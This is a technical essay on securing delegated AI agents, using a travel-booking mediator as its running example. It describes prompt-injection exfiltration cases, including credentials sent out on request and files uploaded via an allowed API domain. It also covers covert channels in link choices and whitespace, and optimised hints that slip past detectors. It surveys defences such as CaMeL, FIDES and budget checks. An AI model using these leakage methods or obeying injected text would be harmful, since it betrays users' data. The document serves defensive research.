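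The differences partly reflect what users can judge. A programmer can often tell whether a command is dangerous, so Claude Code can run a command outside its sandbox if the user approves. Anthropic didn't expect office workers to judge this, and the first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, with no way to grant exceptions. Anthropic later moved the part that communicates with the model out of the virtual machine because a startup fault had made the product unusable, but the agent's code still runs inside. Connectors that users install on their own computers now run outside too, so the virtual machine's network limits don't cover them.

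Anthropic reports two failures in which data got out through a permitted path. In one, during an internal security exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt looked like ordinary work, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the employee had entered the prompt, Claude's defences had no basis for treating it as an attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have helped, by keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach and blocking the upload whatever its purpose.

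The other failure involved Cowork's list of permitted domains. The list included Anthropic's API, the interface that programs use to reach its services, because Cowork can't work without it. Willison reported in January 2026 that PromptArmor had found a way to exploit this. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the API's domain was on the list.

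Anthropic now describes a permitted domain as a "capability grant", because it gives the agent every function available there. The company added a second proxy that accepts requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the token issued for the current Cowork session, so the attacker's key no longer works. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch an outside address. *Claude Pirate*, published by the security blog Embrace The Red in 2025, had recommended a similar rule that Claude's sandbox should communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

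The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from others. An agent that gained full control of the virtual machine might therefore be able to tamper with the proxy. A trip mediator can avoid this by keeping the session token and the check outside the child's environment.

Anthropic also found that widely used sandboxing software held up well, but its own proxy failed. Building the trip mediator from established components would reduce the amount of new code that could contain bugs.

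### Rules on hosts, methods, paths and accounts

A proxy can check a request's method and path as well as its destination. The method might be GET for fetching a page or POST for submitting data, and the path identifies the page or function on the site. Some requests also identify an account, which the proxy can check too.

| Rule | Example for the trip | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Only fare sites A, B and C | Anything the child can submit to those sites |
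| Method | Only GET | Data in the web address |
| Path | Only the search page | Data in the search fields |
| Account | Only the traveller's own login | Anything the account shows to others, such as a public review |

Codex lets users restrict the agent to GET and two similar HTTP methods, which blocks ordinary uploads. However, the agent can still send data out in the URL of a GET request. The restriction can also break ordinary searches, because some fare sites use POST for them.

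Checking the exact address is stricter. OpenAI lets an agent open an address automatically only if an independent web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that address on the public web. An address with a passport number added would fail this test, but so would most live fare searches, because their addresses contain a particular combination of route and dates. When an address fails, OpenAI tells the agent to try another site or warns the user.

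The agent can also leak data through its choice of which addresses to open. Willison (2026) describes a flaw in the web tool of Claude's chat service. The tool could open addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, but it could also follow links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site that got Claude to reveal the user's name, home city and employer through the order in which it followed links, even though Claude only read pages. Anthropic has since removed the tool's ability to follow such links.

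A child's choice of link can carry data, just as its choice of search form can. If each page offers ten links, nine choices can encode a nine-digit passport number.

Content filters are unlikely to detect this. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) points out that they look for forbidden text or known secrets, not for data hidden in harmless-looking output. For example, a key encoded in the spaces between words would pass through the filter.

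When the child searches a known fare site, the mediator can avoid most of these problems by building the search address itself, from the same form it uses for the task message. The child then chooses only which site to search and when. This method needs a template for each site, so it works for three fare sites but not for the open web.

### Enforcing data limits in the network

Companies that run many agents can't write every rule by hand. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, propose enforcing limits on data in the network. The network can check an agent's messages from outside the agent, as a mediator does. Network designers have long routed all traffic from untrusted computers through a point that those computers don't control.

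In their design, each agent has a sidecar, a separate program that intercepts its messages to other agents, tool calls and outside requests. A central control plane, which the agents can't reach, writes the policies and sends them to the sidecars. An agent can't send anything until it receives a capability that names the destination, the kind of data and the purpose. For each message, the sidecar evaluates

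check_flow(sender, recipient, task, labels),

where the labels describe the data. It can then allow the message, remove part of it, refuse it or ask the user. Fixed rules handle the clear cases. A separate engine that considers the context, such as the user's intention and the agent's recent actions, handles the rest.

The main objection is that network devices filter traffic without information about its purpose. The airline should receive the passport number when the traveller books a flight, but not when an agent is only comparing prices. Both requests go to the same company and could look identical. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that fixed network rules can keep an agent away from an unapproved destination but can't stop it from sending too much information to an approved one. Their context engine is meant to prevent this, but some of its information comes from the agent, so a hijacked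 agent could describe a price comparison as a booking.

Splitting the task helps with this problem. The mediator creates each child for one sub-task, so it can set network rules to fit that child's purpose without relying on the child's own account of it. For example, the rules can allow the booking child to send a passport number but treat one from the ticket child as a violation. The rules still can't determine whether a free-text message within a single sub-task reveals too much, such as a request for help at the airport that mentions an illness the airline doesn't need to know about.

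Tran and colleagues describe handling agents that create other agents as an open problem, because fixed rules suit a group of agents that the designer knows in advance. A mediator can handle the simple case by deriving a child's network rules from its grant before the child starts. Updating the rules safely when a child's role changes is harder, which is another reason to end that child and create a new one. The proposal includes no working system or measurements, so nobody yet knows how often the context engine would make mistakes or how much it would slow agents down.

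The design also covers only outgoing traffic. Tran and colleagues expect incoming traffic to be much harder to check, because the information needed for a decision would have to come from the sender, who can hide or fake it.

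## What the child may send back to the parent

Network limits control what leaves the child's environment, but the child's answer has to reach the parent for the search to be useful. If an attacker takes over the child through a fare page, the child can use its answer to ask the parent to email the passport number to the attacker, which the child could not do itself. Premise 7 therefore requires that the child's answer cannot steer the parent.

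Claude Code's auto mode only attaches a warning to a suspicious result, and AgentSandbox's response filter depends on recognising hostile text. Other designs restrict the form of the child's answer or what the parent may do after reading it. Stricter restrictions reduce what the parent can learn from its child.

### A value the parent can pass on but not read

The parent can handle an answer without ever reading it. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed this for assistants that read email. A privileged model has the tools and reads only trusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Between them is the controller, an ordinary program that stores the quarantined model's answers and gives the privileged model only a name for each, such as $VAR1. With the mediator as controller, the trip would go as follows:

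1. The parent requests a fare search, and the mediator starts the child.
2. The child returns a list of fares. The mediator stores it as $VAR1 and tells the parent only that the search has finished.
3. The parent asks the mediator to show the traveller $VAR1 under the heading "Fares to Oslo".
4. The mediator inserts the list, and the traveller picks a flight.

Hostile text in the list never enters the parent's context, so the parent cannot mistake it for an instruction. Unlike Willison's quarantined model, the ticket child has to contact fare sites, so it still needs the network limits.

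Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested an agent that could pass tool results on but never read them. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against the restricted one. But the restricted agent completed only 38 to 57 percent of tasks, depending on the group of tasks, compared with 70 to 99 percent for the ordinary agent. Many tasks require the agent to decide something from what it has found, and repairing software is an extreme case. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, gave an agent 232 bugs to fix but no information from the model that had read the bug reports, and it fixed none.

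The traveller also still reads the list, so any hostile text in it can reach them. Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" and warned that such text could trick the user into copying private data into an attacker's website. Links and images can also leak data through their addresses, so the mediator should show $VAR1 as plain text.

A hidden value can also do harm when the parent uses it. Suppose a user asks the parent agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The parent can plan this without reading the meeting notes, but if an attacker has changed Bob's address in the notes, the document goes to the attacker. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, tracks where each value came from and limits where it may go. Willison later praised it for addressing a flaw in his pattern.

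### Numbers and choices from a fixed list

Willison allowed one exception to his rule. If the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed set of categories, a program can verify the choice and give it to the privileged model. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built a whole design on this idea. The quarantined agent may return

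- whole numbers,
- decimal numbers,
- true or false, and
- a choice from a list of phrases that the developer has written in advance.

The quarantined agent may combine several of these in one answer, but free text can reach the privileged agent only as a hidden value. Jacob and colleagues also limit arrays, which are lists of values, to "some small upper bound", because a long list of numbers could spell out an instruction that the privileged model decodes. They give no figure for the bound, and in both case studies that use arrays, the quarantined agent chooses the length, so anyone who adopts the design has to set a limit.

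The first case study is a shopping agent in a simulated shop with about 1.2 million products. Its quarantined agent gives each customer review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for relevance. The privileged agent receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. The second is a calendar agent that arranges meetings by email. Its quarantined agent turns the other person's messages into time slots from a fixed list. The third is a software repair agent. Its quarantined agent reads the bug report and returns the type of bug, the scale of the repair, and the files and lines that look suspicious. A planner writes three repair plans from this data alone, and a model that has read the report picks one by its number.

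| Case study | Tasks completed, ordinary agent | Tasks completed, protected agent | Attacks that succeeded, ordinary agent | Attacks that succeeded, protected agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (500 requests) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Calendar (100 email threads) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Software repair (180 bugs) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The small gains in the first two studies were only three requests and one email thread, so the protection neither helped nor hurt there. In software repair, the agent fixed about 42 fewer bugs with the protection, a third of those it could otherwise fix, because the fields omit information that bug reports give in words.

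A ticket search resembles the task in the shopping study, since a fare is mostly numbers. But the privileged agent in that study reads each product's title and description, and Jacob and colleagues treat only the reviews as hostile. Everything on a fare page comes from outside, so the parent should not read any of it directly.

Hidden text can also become dangerous later. The protected calendar agent copies a description of the meeting into the user's calendar without reading it. If the trip parent then opens that calendar, it reads whatever the other person wrote. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore keeps copied text labeled with its origin and treats it as untrusted again whenever an agent that can act reads it.

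Jacob and colleagues place no limits on what the privileged agent may tell the quarantined one. They reason that the quarantined agent does not choose actions, so an attacker gains nothing by controlling it. This reasoning is sound for integrity, but the design alone does not protect the traveller's secrets. A parent could put the passport number in the search request without breaking the design's rules, and the ticket child could then pass it to a fare site, so the limits on the task message and the network are still necessary.

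### How much the answer can carry

As with the search form, an answer with N possible values can carry at most log₂ N bits. Suppose the mediator numbers the 20 offers a search has found, and the child returns the number of the best one with its price in whole euros, from 0 to 9,999. The answer then carries up to

log₂ 20 + log₂ 10,000 ≈ 4.3 + 13.3 = 17.6 bits.

Text carries far more. An English keyboard has 95 printable characters, including the space, so each character can carry log₂ 95 ≈ 6.6 bits.

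| Return value | Maximum capacity in bits |
|---|---|
| One of 20 offers | 4.3 |
| A price from 0 to 9,999 | 13.3 |
| Both | 17.6 |
| "Email the passport number to eve@example.com" (44 characters) | 289 |
| A paragraph of 600 characters | 3,942 |

The offer number and price together have less capacity than three characters of text, so the child cannot fit a command into them. Arrays are limited because returning prices for all 20 offers would raise the capacity to 266 bits. With 44 numbers, the child could send the email instruction as one character code per number. The parent has no reason to decode a list of prices as text, but keeping the list short rules this out. A single whole number also needs a limit, since one with hundreds of digits could encode a paragraph. The mediator should also cap the number of searches, because each one brings another answer.

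Limiting how much the child can send back keeps an attacker from passing written commands to the parent, but a short answer can still trigger a harmful action that the parent has already planned. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) points out that one bit can be enough to lead an agent into harmful actions. If the parent plans to email the passport scan whenever a seller requires identification, a "true" from the child causes it to send the scan. The parent may ask a yes-or-no question only if the traveller would accept what it does after either answer.

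### Well-formed answers that are false

Suppose the 20 offers cost between 190 and 610 euros, and a hostile page causes the child to recommend the most expensive one. The answer "offer 14, 610 euros" contains a valid offer number and price, and no instructions. The parent acts on it because it asked the child to choose a fare. Limiting the number of bits in the answer leaves an attacker fewer answers to choose from, but the most expensive fare is still one of them. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent misinformation.

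Seip and colleagues tested attacks of this kind on agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. In 78 tasks, the attacker replaced a value the agent needed with a false one of the same type, such as an email address that closely resembled a colleague's. With the model GPT-5.6 Luna, the attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent in 38.5 percent of the tasks. They never succeeded against SA-CUA, the researchers' own system. SA-CUA completed 69.2 percent of these tasks, and the ordinary agent completed 60.3 percent.

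SA-CUA checks a value in two steps. First, a component that has not seen the value works out what it should be from trusted sources, such as the user's instructions or contact book. Then fixed code compares the two. If a second model were instead asked whether the value looks right, text in the value could persuade it. An attacker could, for example, write into a package's name that it is the right package. With SA-CUA's method, an attacker can make a value fail the check but cannot get a value of their choice through it.

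The mediator can also check the child's price this way. It gets the recommended flight's price directly from the airline and compares it with the child's figure. If the child reports 190 euros for a flight that costs 610, the mediator rejects the answer. An exact spending limit would also stop that purchase, but only after the traveller had chosen the flight.

The child may report a fare accurately even though a cheaper one exists, so the mediator also needs an independent figure for the lowest available fare. It could ask a second fare site for the lowest price on the same route and dates, then reject any recommendation more than 20 euros above it. The 610-euro flight would fail if the second site listed the 190-euro one. The check can't help if both sites get their prices from the same supplier and that supplier is wrong, or if neither lists the cheapest airline. If the mediator can get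 the full list of prices from a source the child can't alter, it can sort the list itself and needs the child only for judgements such as whether a layover is reasonable.

Some facts have no independent source. Seip and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to buy a laptop that meets a certain condition. Often only the seller's information can confirm that a laptop meets it. This partly explains why, on one benchmark run without attacks, SA-CUA completed only 31 to 39 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 58 percent for an unprotected agent.

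A child can also return a false answer when no attacker is involved. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found child agents that returned data for a similar machine or period when they could not get the data requested. The parents, which followed a program written in advance, sometimes used this data without noticing the substitution. A child searching for tickets might likewise find nothing for 3 May and return a fare for 4 May. Its answer should include the dates and airports so that the mediator can compare them with the traveller's request.

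### Labels that restrict later actions

With labels, the parent can receive any kind of answer, but reading it affects what the parent may do next. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, gives all data an integrity label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a secrecy label, public (L) or secret (H). As in Agent libOS, combined data takes the lowest trust and the highest secrecy of its parts. In symbols, where ⊔ means "combined with",

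(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H).

For example, if the parent combines the traveller's calendar with text from a fare page, the result is both untrusted and secret.

FIDES checks the labels before each tool call. An action with serious consequences, such as a payment, must be based on trusted data, and a tool may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. A parent that read the child's free text would therefore be unable to make payments. To avoid this, FIDES puts a result in a hidden variable whenever reading it would make the parent's context less trusted. The parent can pass the variable on, read it and accept the restrictions, or ask a separate model a narrow question about it. The label on that model's answer includes the answer's type, and a policy may allow a payment to depend on a yes-or-no answer because it carries only one bit.

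On AgentDojo, 21 attacks still succeeded when the system hid results without checking the labels. With the checks, none succeeded, and the agent completed between 41 and 59 percent of the tasks in each group. Travel tasks had the lowest completion rate with GPT-4o, but OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, completed 68 percent of them. The tests did not include the narrow questions. Costa and colleagues also did not count attacks that changed the agent's answer without changing its actions or leaking data, such as making it recommend a bad fare.

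CaMeL attaches labels to the values in a program. The privileged model converts the user's request into a short program before it reads any outside data, and a quarantined model extracts values from that data as the program runs. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who changes a recipient's address in a retrieved text. The address's label shows where it came from, so the software that runs the program can refuse to send the document there.

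CaMeL is rigid because it plans everything in advance. When Hu and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, no attacks succeeded, compared with 41.5 percent against an ordinary agent. But CaMeL completed 30.9 percent of tasks, while the ordinary agent completed 61.9 percent. A few percentage points of that loss came from allowing the planner three attempts at each task instead of the usual ten.

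CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that a variable keeps its public label if a secret condition makes the program skip the line that would have changed it. Anyone who sees the variable can then work out the condition. CaMeL also retries a program after a policy blocks it. Whether the block occurred can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. Garby and colleagues designed a programming language that tracks these indirect flows of information, and they give a computer-checked proof of its guarantees. An agent written in the language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with policy checks off. Turning the checks on halved CaMeL's score.

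Labels can also get lost between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL separately in a parent and two children and asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The first child retrieved the applicants' records, which contained an injected instruction to email them to an outsider. Neither the first child nor the parent obeyed it, but the parent put the summary into its message to the second child. The second child treated the whole message as a trusted request and sent the email to the outsider.

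Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives a child its instructions and its data separately. The instructions may not depend on the output of any tool, and the child's planning model can't read the data. Averaged over five models, attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0 percent with multi-CaMeL. On a second benchmark, CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, these losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. In the trip example, the mediator would tell the booking child to book the stored flight and supply its details as data.

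### Asking the user about each use

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, leave more of the decisions to the user. A trusted agent creates an untrusted one to read outside material and receives numbered placeholders in return. The system alerts the user before a placeholder enters a privileged tool call or the final answer, and before the trusted agent follows outside text as instructions, such as a web guide to installing a program. The alert shows the text and where it came from.

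On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an ordinary agent completed 81.4 percent of its tasks, but at least one attack succeeded in 81.4 percent of them. With Prompt Flow Integrity, the agent completed 61.9 percent and no attacks succeeded. But Kim and colleagues counted an attack as failed if the system had alerted the user, regardless of how the user might have answered. Claude Code's users approve more than nine in ten permission prompts, so some of these attacks would probably succeed in practice. Prompt Flow Integrity produced 1.5 alerts per task, compared with 4.1 for a system that requests approval for every tool call.

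### Endorsement and declassification

The parent eventually has to book a flight that an untrusted site described, and the airline has to receive a secret passport number. Both steps require someone to override a label. The price check is an example of endorsement, which means treating untrusted data as trusted after checking it. Sending the passport number to the airline is declassification, the release of secret data to someone who could not otherwise receive it.

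The child must not endorse its own answer. The parent can request an endorsement, but the mediator's fixed code should carry it out using a source the child can't influence. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* describes a similar process, in which a model can propose a value, but the value stays untrusted until trusted code has put it in a standard form, compared it with trusted data and released it for one specified use. An endorsed flight number could go into the booking form but not into an email. If no independent source exists, the traveller has to decide.

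Only the traveller should authorise declassification, either directly or through a rule they gave the mediator in advance. An agent that has read untrusted text should not make this decision, because the text may contain a request for the secret. FIDES enforces this when it applies both of its rules to a tool that sends data. The traveller's approval of a flight could authorise the mediator to release the passport number to that airline only.

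Small declassifications are easy to miss. In Prompt Flow Integrity, the trusted agent names the fields the untrusted agent must fill in, and a field called "arrives before hospital appointment" would reveal the appointment. Kim and colleagues accept this risk because hostile text can't influence the agent that chooses the names. A form with fixed field names avoids the risk.

Endorsing a value should not make it public. If the selection child can see the calendar when it picks a flight, its choice may reveal when the traveller is busy, even after the mediator has confirmed the price. Garby and colleagues prove that an endorsement in their language changes only the integrity label and leaves the protection of secrets intact. Each endorsement is also an explicit command, so a reviewer can find every one in a program.

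### Short hints and free text

Some answers need free text, such as an explanation of why a cheap fare has unusual conditions. Twin Agent allows a small amount of it. Its Explore Agent reads untrusted material, and its Safe Agent carries out the actions. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may write a hint about what to do next. Hints are limited to 100 characters, or 200 on AgentDojo. They can be short because they only have to supply what the Safe Agent still lacks. A detector blocks suspicious hints, and the Safe Agent's instructions describe all hints as untrusted.

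| Benchmark and model | Tasks completed, ordinary agent | Tasks completed, Twin Agent | Attacks that succeeded, ordinary agent | Attacks that succeeded, Twin Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent (business tasks), GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.7% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% |

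Twin Agent loses almost none of its usefulness, even on software repair, where type-directed separation lost a third. But it doesn't guarantee security, because a 100-character hint can carry about 657 bits, enough to fit the email instruction twice. The design assumes that a short injection can't both evade the detector and persuade a strong model. Hu and colleagues tested this by optimising hostile hints and having the bug report tell the Explore Agent to copy them. The Explore Agent always complied, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 of 232 cases (4.7 percent). None of the 11 attacks worked again in five more attempts each, so success depended partly on chance. Longer hints helped the agent finish more tasks but also let more attacks through.

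Twin Agent would also need changes to protect the traveller's secrets. The Explore Agent sees the Safe Agent's history, so if the trip parent had read the passport number, the agent reading the fare pages would see it too. The mediator would have to replace the number with a placeholder from the start.

The loosest option is to give the parent the child's full text with a warning. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compares several versions on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Under attack, the agent completed 60.9 percent of its tasks without a defence, 66.2 percent when the system marked untrusted text as such, and 69.9 percent when it repeated the user's request after the text. An injection detector lowered the figure to 32.0 percent. These percentages measure only task completion, and an agent can complete the user's task while also obeying the attacker.

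Newer models make free text less dangerous. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any added defence, although the attacks did not adapt to the model. Seip and colleagues tried ten of their hardest attacks on two of Anthropic's models with the standard protections on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten, but Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, both times sending a sales report to an impostor whose address resembled a colleague's. Warning a model not to follow instructions in outside text does little to protect against a false address.

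The child searching for tickets can report most of its results without free text. Refund terms are the hardest to reduce to a form, but the child can choose between "refundable", "refundable for a fee" and "non-refundable". The mediator can show the traveller the airline's own wording before payment, as plain text that the parent never reads.

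## Several children and several levels of delegation

The limits described so far apply to one child at a time, but planning a trip may take several children. Besides the ticket child, the parent might create one child to book a hotel and another to order a travel adapter for delivery to the traveller's home. Premise 8 requires that these children together do not regain what each of them lacks. Even if each child stays within its own grants, the children can break this rule by combining their knowledge, operations or spending.

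### Combined knowledge

The ticket child knows the travel dates, and the adapter child knows the traveller's name and address. Together, these facts reveal which home will be empty and when. The facts could end up together in a shared folder if both children save notes there. A service that both children use, such as a search company, could match their queries. The parent could also combine the facts by summarising the whole trip for a third child that books restaurants.

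In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested whether agents notice such combinations. In each of 119 scenarios, several agents each held a table of data that was harmless on its own. In one example, the tables link customer numbers to names, customers to purchases, and products to health conditions through insurance claims. An attacker who questions each agent in turn learns that John has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition, and can infer that he probably suspects he has one.

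With two of the three models, agents that reasoned step by step before answering blocked only 31 to 39 percent of the sensitive queries. When the agents pooled their records of the attacker's questions and any of them could veto an answer, they blocked 86 to 90 percent. Harmless requests that also required several answers succeeded 66 to 70 percent of the time with this defence and 64 to 76 percent without it. The attacker received a correct plan in advance, so an attacker who had to devise one would probably succeed less often.

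The trip mediator can keep a pooled record of everything the children have sent to each outside company, without showing any child the others' data. Before the adapter child gives a shop the home address, the mediator can check whether that shop already has the travel dates.

Search queries are harder to judge because they can reveal facts that they don't state. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,001 research tasks, most of which require an agent to alternate between a company's private documents and the web. A second model saw only the web queries and tried to infer private facts. In one example, the agent searches twice for a grocery chain's traffic growth in 2020, then includes the figure 15 percent in a search for something else. An observer can guess that the chain's traffic grew by 15 percent, which the agent had read in a private document.

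Telling the models to protect privacy had inconsistent effects, and training one only to complete its tasks made leaks worse. When Gurung and colleagues also penalised queries that revealed private information during training, the share of runs in which a small model leaked something fell from 34.0 to 6.5 percent. The test used one agent, but a search company that serves several children can observe the same kind of sequence of queries. The mediator can send different children's queries to different companies, which helps as long as those companies don't share their data.

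Splitting a task also creates new places for data to leak. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' tests, a single agent leaked private data in its final answers in 43.2 percent of runs. Agents that divided the work did so less often, but they also leaked data through shared memory, in 46.7 percent of runs, and through their messages to one another. Giving each child its own folder closes the leak through shared memory, but the parent's messages still need the forms and filters described earlier.

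### Combined operations

Operations that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Suppose the hotel child is allowed to read the passport scan and write to a shared folder, while the ticket child is allowed to read that folder and contact fare sites. The hotel child can copy the scan to the folder, and the ticket child can then send it to a fare site, which neither could do alone.

Muruaga addresses this in *Bounded Agents* by making each decision depend on what the agents have already done. A grant in this system is

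S = (R, A, D, X),

where R is the set of resources, A the types of action, D the classes of data, and X the combinations of actions that the policy prohibits. If the parent holds S₁ and the child's role allows S₂, the child receives

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

Permissions can only shrink from parent to child, as in other attenuation systems, while prohibitions accumulate. Most prohibitions cover a pair of actions, such as reading confidential data and sending a message outside. Once an agent has done one, the system refuses the other for the rest of the session. The policy can also prohibit longer sequences in a fixed order, such as reading a secret, writing it to another file and sending that file to a colleague. Unrelated actions in between don't reset the sequence.

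Before each action, the system checks that

1. the agent has a verified identity in the chain of delegation,
2. the action lies within the agent's grant, completes no prohibited combination and fits the budget,
3. the request belongs to the current task and policy version,
4. any action with a high impact has a single-use approval for exactly that action,
5. the system can record the action in a protected log, and
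6. the action fits the task that the user declared at the start.

If any check fails, the system refuses the action.

Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence of actions can produce a prohibited outcome if every such outcome requires both actions in at least one pair on the list. The system would refuse whichever action came second. The proof assumes that the system decides on one action at a time. Otherwise, two children could each pass the check before the system recorded either action.

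To test the system without relying on the model to resist injections, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. On the AgentDojo benchmark, this produced 609 combinations of a task and an attack. A second benchmark, InjecAgent, added 1,054 cases.

| Attack | Success without the system | Success with the system |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: sending data out | 75–100%, depending on the group of tasks | 0% |
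| AgentDojo: destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulating data | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent: stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: a single harmful action | 100% | 60.4% |

The figure in the last row is high because the system is designed to block combinations of actions, so it does not catch an action that is harmful on its own. Preventing a payment to the wrong recipient, for example, requires a limit on the payment's details. The zeros depend on the list of combinations being complete. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9 percent of the data theft attempts on InjecAgent succeeded.

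For AgentDojo's travel tasks, three pairs and four longer sequences were enough to cover 28 tools. Agents completed 59.8 percent of these tasks without the system, 55.7 percent with every rule enforced, and 60.0 percent when a simulated user could approve actions. Noyan's rules against combinations, which had blocked many legitimate tasks, applied to permissions that an agent merely held, whereas Muruaga's apply only to actions that agents have taken.

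If the mediator keeps one history for the whole session, one child's actions can still block another's. Suppose a rule bans contacting outside sites after reading a secret. Once the booking child reads the passport number, the rule would stop the ticket child's next search, even though the ticket child never saw the number. Muruaga lets the declared task exempt such a pair of actions before the session starts, but an exemption for all agents would also cover a hijacked one. The trip mediator can instead keep a separate history for each child that cannot exchange data with the others. If a file or message later connects two children, the mediator should merge their histories.

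The mediator also has to keep these histories long enough. In Muruaga's tests, an attack that read data in one session and sent it in the next succeeded because the system starts each session with an empty history. Planning a trip over several evenings would create the same gap if notes from the first evening were still available on the second but the history was not.

### Combined spending

Suppose the parent has 600 euros left and creates one child to book tickets and another to book a hotel, each with a limit of 400. Both limits satisfy the attenuation rule, since 400 is less than 600, but together the children can spend 800.

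Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a proposed architecture for systems of agents, state the missing rule. For children that work at the same time with budgets B₁ to Bₙ,

B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ ≤ B_remaining,

where B_remaining is what the parent has left. After the booking child receives 400 euros, the hotel child can receive at most 200. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) also counts the parent's own spending in the sum. If every parent in the tree obeys this stricter rule, all the agents together cannot exceed the original budget. A program can check the planned budgets before the first model call.

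The check and the deduction must also be atomic, like the reservation of money for a payment. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could go as follows:

1. The mediator begins to create the booking child and reads a balance of 600 euros.
2. Before it records a deduction, it begins to create the hotel child and reads 600 again.
3. It finds that 400 is less than 600 in both cases and approves both children.
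4. It records a new balance of 200 twice.

The record now shows 200 euros left, although the children can spend 800. With an atomic reservation, the mediator would have read a balance of 200 for the hotel child and refused the request.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) reproduced this fault with three child agents and a shared limit of 60 cost units. Each child checked the balance before calling a model and recorded the cost afterwards. All three checked before any had recorded a cost, so together they spent 69 units in each of 30 runs. When the program locked the balance and reserved the estimated cost in advance, no run exceeded the limit. The runs were almost identical, so they demonstrate the fault but don't measure how often it occurs. Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents exceeding their budgets in real use, and 11 entries in the wider catalogue describe this race between children.

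Reserving money in advance can also block work that the budget would have covered. Each call cost 23 units, but Khan's program reserved 31 for each, so only one of the three children could proceed under the limit of 60, although two calls would have cost 46. This matters more for model usage, whose cost the mediator has to estimate, than for a flight with a known price.

When several agents share a limit, one component has to keep the count and enforce the limit, or someone has to divide it into separate limits that add up to no more than the total. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, proves that agents that each check only their own use cannot protect a shared total. Heng also tested a team of three agents that could run 20 commands between them. They exceeded the limit in all five runs, and in four of five when they could see a live count. When the surrounding program kept the count and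 refused the twenty-first command, no run exceeded the limit.

Dividing the balance works only if the arithmetic is right. In *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, creating a child moves the child's allowance out of the parent's budget, so the two cannot spend the same money. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent could have gained 100 by giving a child minus 100. The developers added a check to prevent this.

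### Payments with an unknown outcome

Correct allowances can still lead to overspending when a payment's outcome is unclear. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a sequence that could happen on the trip. The booking child and the hotel child each receive 300 of the 600 euros. The booking child sends a 300-euro payment, but the airline's reply gets lost. After a timeout, the mediator assumes the payment failed and gives the 300 euros to the hotel child, which spends 600. The airline then completes the original payment, bringing total spending to 900 euros, although the allowances never added up to more than 600.

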